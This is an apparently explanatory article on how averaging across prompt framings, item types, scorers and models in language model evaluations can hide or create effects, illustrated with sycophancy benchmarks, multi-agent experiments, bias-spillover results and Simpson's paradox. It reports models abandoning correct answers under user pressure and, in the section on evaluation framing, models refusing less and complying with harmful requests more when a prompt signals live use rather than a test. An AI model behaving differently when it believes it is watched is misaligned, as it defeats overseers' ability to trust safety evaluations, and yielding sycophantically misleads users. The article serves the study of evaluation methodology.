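# Pooling experimental conditions in language model evaluations: how averages hide or create findings

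## What does it mean to pool conditions in a language model evaluation?

A language model evaluation is a test of how a model behaves on a fixed collection of tasks, such as exam questions, coding problems or requests that a safe model should refuse. Researchers rarely run such a test in only one way. They change the wording of the prompt, mix several kinds of question, or have more than one program grade the answers, and at the end they usually publish one average. Pooling means combining results from different settings of a test into a single figure. That figure may be a score, such as 71% correct, or an effect, such as a gain of four points from a new instruction. Effects need the greater care, because they can differ between settings in sign as well as in size. (Averaging a model's internal activations over tokens, the word fragments it processes, also goes by the name of pooling and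 is a different matter.)

### The parts of an evaluation

Miller (2024) writes in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that evaluations are experiments, but the people who run them have largely ignored how other sciences plan and analyze experiments. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluation results, likewise treats a score as a noisy estimate of some underlying quantity.

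An *item* is one test question, task or scenario. A *run* is one response by the model to one item. A *scorer* labels that response, and may be a program that matches text, another language model or a person. An *arm* is one side of a comparison, such as "instruction added" or "no instruction", and a *contrast* is the difference between two arms that researchers report as the effect. A *condition* is one setting under which researchers run the items, such as a prompt framing, an item type or a number of worked examples in the prompt. In a well-designed study, every condition includes both arms.

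Whether something counts as an arm or a condition depends on the purpose of the study. If a researcher wants to know whether polite wording helps, polite and blunt prompts are the two arms. If a researcher wants to know whether a new model beats an old one, and tries both wordings in case the wording affects the result, the models are the arms and the wordings are the conditions.

SycEval has all these parts. It is a benchmark for sycophancy, a model's tendency to give up an answer because the user disagrees. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026) audited the benchmark and described its design in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*. The items are mathematics problems and medical questions. A script supplies the user's objection, and a second language model judges whether the tested model gave way. In one arm the objection comes before the model has answered, and in the other it comes after. The conditions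 within each arm are four strengths of objection, from bare disagreement up to an invented citation. On the mathematics problems, SycEval's published rates were 61.75% for objections made before the answer and 56.52% for objections made after it. This contrast of 5.23 percentage points pools all four strengths.

### Where averaging enters

Even a single condition involves averaging, because every score is an average over items and often over repeated runs. Gupta and colleagues drew 20 responses per item in each arm because a model that gives way in a fifth of its responses would appear never to give way if they recorded only its most likely one.

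Prompt wording is the most familiar addition. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026), accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, ranged only from 83.9% to 85.3% across four wordings. Framing also changes the situation the prompt describes. For example, *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) presented the same piece of evidence once as a reference note and once as the user's own opinion.

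Protocols can matter far more. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) gave several older open models the same science questions under two common protocols. One compares the probabilities the model assigns to each full answer, and the other lists the options and has the model choose a letter. Switching from the first to the second raised Mistral-7B's score from 50.1% to 72.4% and lowered GPT-NeoX-20B's from 38.0% to 26.6%. Averaging the two protocols would give Mistral-7B about 61%, which is not its score under either one.

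Scorers are another source of variation. On a set of safety items, Messing traced 43.8% of the variance to the choice among three judge models, 16.7% to judges disagreeing about particular items, and less than 0.5% to prompt wording. On MMLU, which uses an answer key instead of a judge, differences between questions were the main source of variance. It is therefore hard to know in advance which conditions are risky to average over. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), which varied a judge model's instructions on the Arena-Hard benchmark, also cautions that similar aggregate scores do not show that the individual verdicts match.

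Many headline figures average over both models and tasks. For example, Gupta and colleagues cite a finding by Laban and colleagues that models change 46% of their answers when asked only "are you sure?" That figure is a mean across ten models and seven tasks, so the rate for any one model on any one task may differ.

Statisticians sort these sources of variation into random and fixed factors, a distinction explained in the tutorial *Experimental Design and Analysis for AI Researchers* by Hermann, Hu and Mozer. An experimenter draws the levels of a random factor from a large set in order to generalize to the rest of it, and picks the levels of a fixed factor because those particular levels are of interest. Messing treats items and prompt wordings as random, and models and sampling temperature (the setting that controls how varied the responses are) as fixed. Averaging over a random factor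 reduces noise in the estimate of an already defined quantity, the average over the larger set. The levels of a fixed factor don't represent a larger set, so someone has to decide how much each level should count in the average.

### The weighted average

That decision has a simple mathematical form. Write $d_c$ for the *per-condition effect*, which is the contrast computed inside condition $c$ alone. The *pooled effect* $D$ is then

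$$D = \sum_c w_c \, d_c$$

where the weights $w_c$ are zero or positive and add up to 1. Hait (2026), in *Target-Aware Sequential Inference*, uses the same formula for comparing two systems, with the older word "strata" for conditions. In one of Hait's simulations there are four conditions with effects of 8, 4, 12 and 3 points and weights of 0.55, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. The pooled effect is 4.4 + 0.8 + 1.8 + 0.3 = 7.3 points. With equal weights it would be 6.75 points, from exactly the same behavior.

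Two sets of weights are in common use, often without anyone having chosen them. Equal weights give each of $k$ conditions a weight of $1/k$, and researchers apply them whenever they compute one effect per condition and take the plain mean. Run-count weights set $w_c = n_c/N$, the number of runs in the condition divided by the total. They arise when researchers put all the runs in one file and subtract one arm's average from the other's. (This holds only if both arms have the same *condition mix*, the share of an arm's runs that comes from each condition; unequal mixes bring in an error of their own.)

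Equal weights give the expected effect for a user who is equally likely to meet each condition. Run-count weights give it for a user who meets the conditions as often as they appear in the test, which may only reflect which items were easy to write. Equal weights also depend on the designer's choices, because splitting one condition into two doubles its weight relative to each of the others. Any average therefore assumes a particular mix of uses. Hait separates the target weights, which define the quantity of interest, from the sampling plan, which determines how many runs each condition gets. A team can use half its runs on a rare condition to measure it well and still give it a weight of 2%.

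MMLU's subjects differ in size, so a model's overall score can depend on how they are weighted. Biderman and colleagues note that MMLU's creators averaged over all questions, where others might average the subject scores. Hait recomputed public results for 15 models under three weightings. Llama-3-70B-Instruct led the runner-up, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, by 9.8 points with subjects weighted equally, by 10.7 with questions weighted equally, and by 10.5 with science and quantitative subjects counted double. The ranking of all 15 models stayed the same. Llama's lead ranged from 0.3 to 31.6 points across the 57 subjects, so no weighting of them could have put Mixtral ahead. Hait also points out that the three weightings are close variants of one benchmark's composition, so the stable ranking is weak evidence about a deployment where, say, nine in ten questions concern law.

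### Intervals, pairs and interactions

Pooled and per-condition effects are both estimates. Miller treats the items as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions, so a second draw would probably give a slightly different score. The standard error measures the typical size of these chance differences. For items marked right or wrong, it is $\sqrt{s(1-s)/n}$, where $s$ is the share correct and $n$ is the number of items. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, and about 95% of intervals built this way contain the true value. If a model gets 70% correct, the interval runs from about 64% to 76% with 200 items and from about 61% to 79% with 100. Estimates for separate conditions use fewer items and are therefore less precise, which is one good reason to pool. The formula assumes that items are independent. Questions that share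 a source, such as a reading passage, form a *cluster* and need a different calculation.

The right interval for a score depends on what the score measures. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) addressed this in a technical report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). NIST's summary, *New Report*, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the benchmark's own questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they account for the chance selection of the benchmark's questions. Two models may therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

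A *paired comparison* runs both arms on the same items and analyzes the difference on each item. Hermann and colleagues illustrate the benefit with five accuracy figures for each of two models, averaging 51 for model A and 41 for model B. If the figures come from unrelated splits of the data, the 95% interval for the ten-point difference is roughly −25 to +45, too wide to show which model is better. If the same figures are instead paired by split, model A leads by 5 to 15 points on every split, and the interval narrows to about 6 to 14. Pairing removes the variation that the arms share, such as some items being hard for both models.

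An *interaction* occurs when the size or sign of an effect depends on the condition. Gupta and colleagues found a large one in SycEval, which uses objections of four strengths. When the two weakest objections come after the model's answer, they don't propose an alternative answer, so Gupta and colleagues added an arm in which they do. In Llama-3.1-8B, naming an alternative raised the share of responses that followed the user by 49.5 points for a bare objection and by 47.5 points when the user also claimed expertise. At the two higher strengths, where the original wording already names an answer, the effect was only a few points. The effect pooled over the four strengths was 26.8 points, which is far from the effect at any one of them.

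An interaction, the difference between the effects in two conditions, is harder to measure than the pooled effect, which is their average. If the conditions are independent, equal in size and similarly noisy, the standard error of the difference is twice that of the average, so a study needs four times as many items to estimate the interaction as precisely as the pooled effect. Effects that look different in the two conditions may differ only by chance.

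### The re-check example

In an invented evaluation, a model answers 200 questions, getting 100 right and 100 wrong, and a user objects to every answer. The evaluation has two arms. In one, the model receives only the objection. In the other, it also receives an instruction to re-check its work before replying. Both arms continue from the same first answers, which makes 400 runs, and a scorer marks each final answer right or wrong.

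The contrast is the share of correct final answers with the re-check instruction minus the share without it. The comparison is paired, so each item contributes +1 if only the arm with the instruction ends with the right answer, −1 if only the arm without it does, and 0 if both or neither do. The two conditions are "first answer wrong" and "first answer right". Because the first answer comes before the instruction, the instruction cannot affect which condition an item belongs to.

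This split has precedents. Ma and colleagues divide their questions by whether the first answer was correct, and measure abandoned right answers in one group and corrected wrong answers in the other. *Not One Belief* (2026) also counts changes from correct to incorrect separately from the reverse. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) is a closer match for the added instruction, because its second stage adds an anti-sycophancy instruction and tracks whether previously correct answers stay correct. In each case, the reason for the split is that changing a wrong answer can correct it, while changing a right answer makes it wrong. An instruction that makes a model more or less likely to change its answer may therefore have opposite effects in the two conditions, and these can cancel in an average.

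With 100 items in each condition, equal weights and run-count weights coincide, and the pooled effect is

$$D = 0.5 \, d_{\text{wrong}} + 0.5 \, d_{\text{right}}$$

These weights describe a model that is wrong half the time and a user who objects whether or not the answer is right. Among the small open models that Ma and colleagues tested, first-answer accuracy ranged from 21.8% for Gemma-3-4B on questions about obscure people and things to 80.7% for Qwen3-8B on mathematical reasoning. If users objected to every answer, the weight on $d_{\text{right}}$ would be about 0.22 in the first setting and 0.81 in the second. If they objected mainly to mistakes, it would be lower in both.

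## How can an average hide large effects?

The same pooled effect near zero can have several explanations. The change being tested may have done nothing. It may have helped in some conditions and hurt in others, which is called *cancellation*. Or it may have had a strong effect in a few conditions and none in the rest, which is called *dilution*.

### Cancellation

Suppose that the invented re-check evaluation gives these results:

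| Condition | Items | Correct without the instruction | Correct with the instruction | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer wrong | 100 | 30% | 50% | +20 points |
| First answer right | 100 | 90% | 70% | −20 points |
| Both | 200 | 60% | 60% | 0 points |

Without the instruction, the model corrects 30 of its wrong answers and abandons 10 of its right ones after the user objects. With the instruction, it corrects 50 and abandons 30. The instruction makes the model more likely to change its answer, whether or not the answer was right.

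More data would not reveal the two effects in the pooled figure. At least 40 items have different outcomes in the two arms, 20 better and 20 worse. If exactly 40 do, the 95% interval for the pooled effect runs from about −6 to +6 points. With 2,000 items it would narrow to about −2 to +2, still centered on zero. The separate intervals are about +12 to +28 and −28 to −12, so both exclude zero even with 100 items each.

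The pooled effect of zero also depends on an equal mix of right and wrong first answers. If the two effects stayed at +20 and −20 points, the pooled effect would be 0.78 × 20 − 0.22 × 20 = +11.2 points at the lowest first-answer accuracy that Ma and colleagues measured (about 22%) and −12.4 points at the highest (about 81%). Two teams could therefore test the same instruction and reach opposite conclusions, even if both did the arithmetic correctly.

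Comparing answers to individual items can suggest that an average is hiding large effects in opposite directions. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) compares prompts with and without worked examples across 14 models, 160 logic problems and three sampling temperatures. Adding the examples lowered mean accuracy by 3.57 percentage points. Of the 6,720 pairs of answers, 786 were right only without the examples and 546 were right only with them, so about a fifth of the outcomes changed. This is a reason to look for effects that cancel out, but it does not establish them, because sampling is partly random and some answers would change even if the researchers ran the same prompt twice.

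The conditions can also be different prompt wordings. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) reports that some wordings push a model towards items with a given feature while others push it away. For example, a model asked which of two names it would put first overwhelmingly picks the alphabetically earlier one. Small samples can also make results vary between wordings, so the paper uses Levene's test, which compares spreads, to check whether the variation is larger than chance would produce.

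### Right and wrong messages between models

Some of the largest opposite effects come from multi-agent systems, in which several language models work on a task and pass messages to each other. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied a simple version. An upstream model drafts an answer with its reasoning. A second model, the receiver, sees this draft together with the question and relevant evidence, such as text passages or a database's structure, and gives the final answer. The experiments covered five benchmarks and five receivers, all at temperature 0, and compared the receiver's answer to each item when the message was absent, in its original form, or with its conclusion reversed.

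Another model rewrote the message to reverse its conclusion, keeping the step-by-step format and much of the cited evidence. This made wrong draft answers right and right ones wrong. The table shows the resulting change in the receiver's accuracy, in points, on three benchmarks whose questions require combining several facts. The two right-hand columns are illustrative calculations. Gong and colleagues reported the two cases separately and did not average them.

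| Benchmark | Wrong conclusion corrected | Right conclusion corrupted | Equal-weight average | Average weighted by items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LBMusique | +42.2 | −39.4 | +1.4 | −3.7 |
| HotpotQA | +22.7 | −35.9 | −6.6 | −6.6 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | +46.0 | −72.1 | −13.1 | −56.4 |

The 95% intervals for the three corrections are 31.6 to 53.1, 15.1 to 30.4 and 25.0 to 67.9 points. The interval for the corruption on 2WikiMultihopQA is −81.4 to −61.9. All six effects are statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce differences so large, but the figures vary between runs. A separate run on HotpotQA gave +29.7 and −39.0.

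On LBMusique, changing a message's conclusion raised or lowered accuracy by about 40 points, but the equal-weight average of +1.4 would make the conclusion seem almost irrelevant. The two averages are so far apart on 2WikiMultihopQA because only 16 of the 120 original drafts were wrong.

In the same research, when the receiver had evidence, adding the original message changed accuracy by an average of −0.6 points (interval −4.1 to +3.3) across receivers and benchmarks, because help and harm nearly canceled. Individual effects ranged from −12.7 points for glm-5 on database queries to +23.2 for gpt-4o-mini on reading comprehension. Effects also canceled within a single model and benchmark. In a control experiment on HotpotQA, the message changed deepseek-v3.2's accuracy by −0.0 points overall (−3.4 to +3.3), but where the draft was wrong, it changed nine answers from right to wrong and none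 from wrong to right.

Splitting the results once may not be enough to reveal the pattern. When kimi-k2.6 wrote the drafts for LBMusique, its wrong messages appeared to raise the receiver's score by 10.5 points on average across 87 items. Gong and colleagues then separated the items by whether the receiver could solve them without the message. Wrong messages lowered the score by 22.8 points on the 18 items the receiver could solve alone and raised it by 19.1 points on the other 69.

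Part of that contrast would appear even if the changes were random, because an item that the receiver already gets right can only get worse and one that it gets wrong can only improve. Some independent evidence suggests that the gains were real. In 86% of the items that improved, the right answer appeared somewhere in kimi-k2.6's reasoning even though its conclusion was wrong. Splitting by whether the draft is right avoids the problem because it does not use the receiver's results. The re-check example also avoids it, because its conditions depend on the first answer and not on the final answer in either arm.

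### Ambiguous questions and bias spillover

In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) found a reassuring pooled result, although the result in one condition was not reassuring. They trained three open models to give less gender-biased answers and tested whether this made the models worse on other characteristics, such as age, religion and physical appearance. This side effect is called bias spillover.

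The test was BBQ, a multiple-choice benchmark of social bias. Half of its questions are ambiguous. In one, parents are choosing between a male and a female preschool teacher, and the question is who is a good teacher. The right answer is that the question can't be answered. The other half are disambiguated by added facts that point to one person, such as the male teacher's longer experience and the female teacher's bad reviews.

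With both kinds of question combined, accuracy rose for every characteristic in all three models, so there was no sign of spillover. Separating them showed a loss on ambiguous questions about physical appearance. The changes, in percentage points, were:

| Model | Ambiguous | Disambiguated | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | −11.02 | +25.13 | +6.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −14.34 | +20.25 | +2.98 |
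| Qwen 2.5 7B | −2.41 | +8.75 | +3.18 |

All three losses are statistically significant. Evidence of spillover to other characteristics is weaker. Llama's accuracy on ambiguous questions also fell by 5.63 points for sexual orientation and 3.98 for disability, but neither result replicated in the other two models. Splitting the results by context but not by characteristic would still have hidden the losses, because mean accuracy on ambiguous questions rose by 2.8 to 3.7 points in each model.

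It is less clear that the losses represent more bias. A model that becomes more willing to name a person will do better when the facts identify one and worse when they do not, even if it names people without regard to stereotypes. Accuracy does not distinguish this willingness from growing prejudice about appearance. Paraschou and colleagues also acknowledge that their training and test questions came from the same benchmark, which makes it hard to separate what the models learned about fairness from what they learned about the format.

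They call their result an instance of Simpson's paradox, in the broad sense that an overall relationship reverses or disappears when the data are split. The stricter term, Simpson's reversal, means that the pooled difference has the opposite sign from the difference in every condition. That did not happen here, since the pooled gains have the same sign as the gains on disambiguated questions, so "masking" describes the result better than "reversal". Such a reversal would be impossible if both arms had the same mix of conditions, because the pooled effect would then be a weighted average of the per-condition effects and would have to lie between the smallest and the largest of them.

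The distinction affects how to read the pooled figure. In a Simpson's reversal, the difference between the arms comes partly from their different mixes of conditions, so the pooled figure is a poor estimate of the effect of the change. Here, the pooled gain is a reasonable description of performance on a test that is half ambiguous, and the fault is that it leaves out a loss of up to 14 points. (The mixes were not perfectly equal. Mistral gave more unusable answers before training, especially to disambiguated questions, which is why its pooled gain is 6.45 points and not the midpoint of 7.06.)

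### Dilution

An average can also hide a large effect when accuracy doesn't fall in any condition. If an instruction raises accuracy by 20 points in one of ten equally weighted conditions and has no effect in the other nine, the pooled effect is 0.1 × 20 = 2 points. A reader would probably take this to mean a slight improvement in every condition.

Pooling also makes the effect harder to detect, despite using ten times as much data. Suppose the standard error is 5 points in each condition. The 20-point effect is four standard errors from zero, which is strong evidence. The standard error of the pooled effect is $5/\sqrt{10}$, or about 1.6 points, so the pooled effect of 2 points is only about 1.3 standard errors from zero. Its 95% interval, roughly −1 to +5, includes zero. In general, when only one of $k$ equally noisy conditions has an effect, pooling divides the effect by $k$ but the standard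 error only by $\sqrt{k}$.

*Causal quartets* (2023) illustrates the problem with four plots of individual effects, each averaging 0.1. The effect is the same for everyone in the first plot, varies a little in the second, varies a lot in the third, and is occasionally large in the fourth. In a second set of plots with the same average, the effect depends on something known in advance. One of these plots shows large effects only in a middle zone. Language model evaluations could easily produce that pattern. An instruction might help on questions of medium difficulty but make no difference on easy ones, which the model already answers correctly, or on hard ones, which it cannot answer with or without the instruction.

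In most real cases, the large effect appears in more than one in ten conditions. In SycEval, naming an alternative answer had a large effect in half of the conditions, so the average was still large enough to notice.

### Evaluation framing

A pilot study of safety tests, *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026), shows both mechanisms and how much they can depend on the scorer. It examined whether models respond differently when a prompt presents a request as a test. The study used 20 items, ranging from requests for malware to a request for a plot summary of *Pride and Prejudice*, with two wordings of each. A short prefix described the request as part of an internal safety evaluation, a message from a user in a live interaction, or a standalone request. Each model gave seven responses to every combination of item, wording and prefix, for a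 total of 840. The main scorer was another language model, Qwen2.5-32B, which did not see the prefix.

In the comparison between evaluation and live use, the two prefixes are the arms and the models are the conditions. The table gives the rate under the evaluation prefix minus the rate under the live-use prefix, in percentage points. The last row is again an illustrative calculation.

| Model | Refusals | Harmful compliance |
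|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | +4.3 | −3.6 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | −15.0 | +12.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | −8.9 | +9.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −19.6 | +17.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | −7.1 | 0.0 |
| Equal-weight average | −9.3 | +7.1 |

Four of the five models refused more often when the prompt described live use, but OLMo refused more often under the evaluation prefix. A developer who saw only the averages might conclude that safety tests overstate harmful behavior in general, which would be wrong for OLMo.

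OLMo's difference of +4.3 points is not convincing by itself. Its *p*-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the prefix had no effect, is 0.141. Phi and Llama-3.1-70B also missed the usual threshold of 0.05, though narrowly. Better evidence comes from a direct test of the interaction, in which the prefix affected refusals differently in OLMo than in each of the other four models (*p* ≤ 0.025). OLMo also refused 11.8 points more often under the evaluation prefix than when the request stood alone (*p* = 0.007). An earlier version of OLMo, not yet trained to follow instructions, refused 10.7 points less often under the evaluation prefix than under the live-use one, so the direction of the effect appears to have changed during that training.

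OLMo's overall 3.6-point reduction in harmful compliance is an example of dilution. Fourteen of the 20 items showed no difference between the two prefixes, while the other six all showed less harmful compliance under evaluation, averaging about 12 points. That average probably overestimates the effect on new items, because the six were selected by their results. Some dilution was inevitable, since a plot summary gives the model nothing harmful to comply with. One item accounted for 29 of OLMo's 48 harmful responses.

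Burnat and Davidson then had a second scorer, Llama-Guard-3-8B, label all the responses as safe or unsafe. OLMo still gave fewer harmful responses under evaluation than under live use, by 2.5 points. But the estimated differences between OLMo and the other four models shrank to about a third or less, and only the one for Llama-3.1-8B remained statistically significant, compared with three of the four for harmful compliance under the first scorer.

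This does not show that the first scorer, Qwen, was wrong, because Qwen judged whether a response helped with a harmful task, while Llama-Guard judged whether it contained unsafe material. Llama-Guard labeled some refusals unsafe because they repeated the dangerous topic. It also initially labeled 45% of empty responses unsafe, which Burnat and Davidson corrected to safe. Llama-Guard did not measure refusals, so the refusal column was not checked in the same way. With only 20 items, the difference between model families in harmful compliance is a tentative finding that holds under one definition of harm.

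### When a near-zero average is the right answer

The pooled effect of zero can still be the correct basis for a decision when someone has to give the re-check instruction after every objection or not at all. If right and wrong first answers are equally common, and correcting a mistake is worth as much as keeping a right answer, the two 20-point effects cancel out and the instruction makes no overall difference.

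Those conditions are fairly strict. A user whose model is right 81% of the time would lose about 12 points from the same instruction. The pooled gain in the BBQ results also gives equal weight to naming a person without evidence and failing to name one when the evidence is clear, but a company that screens job applicants might regard the first error as much worse.

Per-condition effects are most useful when the decision can vary from case to case. *Causal Inference* (2025), an overview of the field, describes the equivalent quantity as central to personalized decisions. That quantity is the average effect among cases with given characteristics. But those characteristics have to be known when the decision is made. In the re-check example, the system can't identify which first answers are wrong, and if it could, it would have little need for the instruction. At most, it could use a rough substitute,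 such as giving the instruction only in subjects where the model is usually wrong.

The multi-agent experiments show roughly how good such a substitute must be. With gpt-4o-mini as the receiver, removing every message lowered accuracy by 1.3 points on BIRD, a benchmark of database queries, by 7.7 on LBMusique and by 21.8 on 2WikiMultihopQA. Removing only the wrong messages would have raised accuracy, but that requires a detector. Gong and colleagues estimated what share of flagged messages must be wrong for removal to help, and tested gemini-2.5-pro as the detector. On BIRD, where 61% of drafts were wrong, the required share was about 66%, and 92% of the messages the detector flagged were wrong. Removing the flagged messages raised accuracy from 40% to 46%, although with 150 items the intervals overlap considerably. On 2WikiMultihopQA, where 13% of drafts were wrong, the required share was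 about 94%, but only 35% of the flagged messages were wrong. With that detector, it would be better to keep every message, as the pooled effect already indicated.

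## How can an average show an effect that no condition has?

In the examples of cancellation and dilution, both arms had the same or nearly the same mix of conditions, and each pooled effect was an average of the per-condition effects. When the mixes differ, the difference between the arms' overall scores also reflects differences between the conditions, such as one containing harder items. The overall scores can then show a gain that no condition shows, or a loss when every condition shows a gain.

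### Separating effects from mixes

Write $a_c$ for the share of the control arm's runs that fall in condition $c$, and $r_c$ for the share of those runs that are correct. For the treated arm, which receives the new instruction or other change, write $b_c$ and $t_c$. The pooled difference is then $\sum_c b_c t_c - \sum_c a_c r_c$. Adding and subtracting $\sum_c a_c t_c$, the score that the treated arm would have had with the control arm's mix, splits the difference in two:

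$$\sum_c b_c t_c - \sum_c a_c r_c = \sum_c a_c (t_c - r_c) + \sum_c (b_c - a_c)\, t_c$$

The first sum on the right is the average of the per-condition effects, weighted by the control arm's mix. The second is the change in mix multiplied by the treated arm's rates, which is zero if the mixes are equal. If the arms perform identically in every condition, the first sum is zero and any difference between the averages comes only from the change in mix.

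Suppose the re-check evaluation has 100 hard items and 100 easy ones, and the instruction doesn't change accuracy on either. It does make the model write more, and 60 responses to hard items reach the length limit before giving an answer. The researchers drop those 60 runs.

| Arm | Hard items | Easy items | All scored runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the instruction | 40 of 100 (40%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
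| With the instruction | 16 of 40 (40%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 96 of 140 (68.6%) |

Average accuracy is 8.6 points higher with the instruction because the share of easy items among the scored runs rose from 50% to 71.4%. Accuracy is 80% on easy items and 40% on the rest, so the increase of 21.4 percentage points in the share of easy items adds 0.214 × 40 = 8.6 points, which accounts for the instruction's entire apparent effect.

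The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) calls an association that exists overall but in none of the subgroups Yule's Association Paradox, after the statistician George Udny Yule. In one of its examples, people who sleep in their clothes are more likely to wake up with a headache, but the link disappears among people who drank the same amount the night before.

With two conditions, the false effect is the change in one condition's share multiplied by the gap between the treated arm's two rates, so it can be large even when few runs are missing. With a 40-point gap, losing 18 of the 100 hard runs produces a gain of 2 points, which could easily pass for a modest improvement. Collecting more data makes the false gain look more convincing. If all runs are independent, the 95% interval for the 8.6-point gain is about −2 to +19, so a careful reader might attribute the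 gain to chance. With ten times as many runs and the same share of them missing, the interval would be about +5 to +12, which excludes zero.

### A reversal in kidney-stone treatment

A Simpson's reversal occurs when the second sum is larger than the first and has the opposite sign. The best-known real case is a comparison of kidney stone treatments that Charig and colleagues published in 1986. *Confounding and Simpson's paradox* (Julious and Mullee, 1994) reanalyzed the data, which covered 350 patients who had open surgery and 350 who had percutaneous nephrolithotomy, a keyhole procedure. *Probability Reversal and the Disjunction Effect in Reasoning Systems* (Kak, 2017) reprints the counts of successful treatments but labels the two stone sizes as two studies.

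| Stones | Open surgery | Keyhole procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery had a higher success rate than keyhole surgery for both small and large kidney stones, but a lower rate overall. This happened because large stones were harder to treat, and three-quarters of the open-surgery patients had them, compared with 23% of the keyhole patients. *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* points out that success rates differed more by stone size (88% for small and 72% for large) than by treatment (83% for keyhole and 78% for open surgery).

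With the keyhole procedure as the control arm, the first sum is +5.9 points and the second is −10.5, which add up to the pooled difference of −4.6. The split depends slightly on the choice of baseline, because open surgery's advantage was larger for small stones. If we instead weight the effects by open surgery's mix and multiply the change in mix by the keyhole rates, the sums are +4.8 and −9.4, and the total is the same.

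Another remedy is to give both treatments the same mix of small and large stones. *Causal Confirmation Measures* uses the mix among all 700 patients, 51% small and 49% large. With that mix, open surgery would succeed in 83.3% of cases and the keyhole procedure in 77.9%.

Complete reversals are probably uncommon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations by Pavlides and Perlman in which reversals occurred in no more than about 3% of randomly generated tables, but it cautions that real data may not resemble those tables. Even without a reversal, an average can show a false gain or misstate the size of a real one if the conditions differ in difficulty and the averages being compared mix them in different proportions.

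### Which table to trust

The same numbers can support either the split table or the pooled one, so the split table is not always the right one. Kak gives an example from the statisticians Dennis Lindley and Melvin Novick, in which 40 patients receive a treatment and 40 do not. Among men, 60% of treated patients and 70% of untreated ones improve. Among women, 20% of treated patients and 30% of untreated ones improve. Overall, however, 50% of treated patients and only 40% of untreated ones improve, because 30 of the 40 treated patients are men and 30 of the 40 untreated ones are women.

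The treatment cannot have changed anyone's sex, so if sex is the only relevant difference between the groups, the split table is right and the treatment does harm. Now suppose the rows are instead "low blood pressure after treatment" and "high blood pressure after treatment", with every count unchanged. *Causal Inference* describes a textbook example that relabels its rows this way. If patients were otherwise alike at the start, the treatment moved 20 more of them into the low-pressure group, where people do much better. The pooled comparison includes this benefit, but splitting the table removes it. Splitting also compares unlike patients, since those whose pressure stayed high despite treatment may have been the sickest.

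Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, argues that no statistical test can determine which of the two tables to use, because the answer depends on what caused what. To estimate a treatment's whole effect, an analyst should split the data by variables that influence both which treatment a patient receives and the outcome, but not by variables that the treatment changes. Pearl also gives cases in which the treatment doesn't influence a variable and the pooled data are still correct, so timing alone doesn't settle whether to split by a variable. Philosophers still debate how far this account reaches, and Dong, Cai and Zhao, in *Simpson's Paradox Beyond Confounding*, contend that it doesn't explain every reversal.

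Splitting the kidney stone data by size is reasonable because surgeons can consider size when they choose a treatment. It still assumes that the patients did not differ in other important ways, such as general health. In an evaluation, the researchers can assign the arms themselves and give both the same items, so item difficulty does not affect which arm an item enters.

Cases are harder when the model's own behavior defines the conditions. The original re-check example splits items by whether the first answer was right, which is safe because the instruction comes after that answer and can't change it. But suppose a developer puts the instruction in the system prompt, which the model receives before the conversation begins, and the number of right first answers rises from 100 to 120 out of 200. If the model still ends with the right answer in 30% of conversations that start wrong and 90%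 of those that start right, final accuracy rises from 60% to 66%. Neither condition shows an effect, because the entire gain comes from more conversations starting with a right answer. The gain is still real, since users receive 12 more correct final answers in every 200 conversations.

The formula gives the same kind of result for this example as for the 60 truncated runs, where the gain was false. Truncation only removed hard items from the score, without making any item easier. In this example, the system prompt moved items from a worse condition to a better one, and all 200 still counted.

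### How the mixes become unequal

Researchers usually plan equal mixes, and then lose them between running the test and calculating the score. This can happen in several ways:

- One arm refuses more often, and the researchers compute accuracy only over the questions it answered.
- Longer responses in one arm reach the length limit before the model gives an answer.
- A scoring program cannot read some responses because they are in an unexpected format. Mistral's unusable answers in the bias-spillover experiment had this effect on a small scale.
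- Slow runs exceed a time limit, which is more likely on tasks that need many steps.
- The arms never had the same items, as when researchers compare a new model's score with an older model's published score on a different selection of questions.

Early Covid-19 figures illustrate the last problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the share of known cases who died was higher in Italy than in China overall, but higher in China within every age group.

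Dropping failed runs assumes that they would have turned out like the remaining ones. The truncated example is a mild case because the 60 lost runs were typical of hard items, so accuracy on hard items stayed at 40%. But a model may well write its longest responses in the runs it gets wrong. If all 60 lost runs would have been wrong, the other 40 would all be correct, and accuracy on hard items would appear to rise from 40% to 100%. The pooled score would be 120 of 140, or 85.7%. Splitting the results by difficulty would not expose this error, because the false increase would also appear within the hard items.

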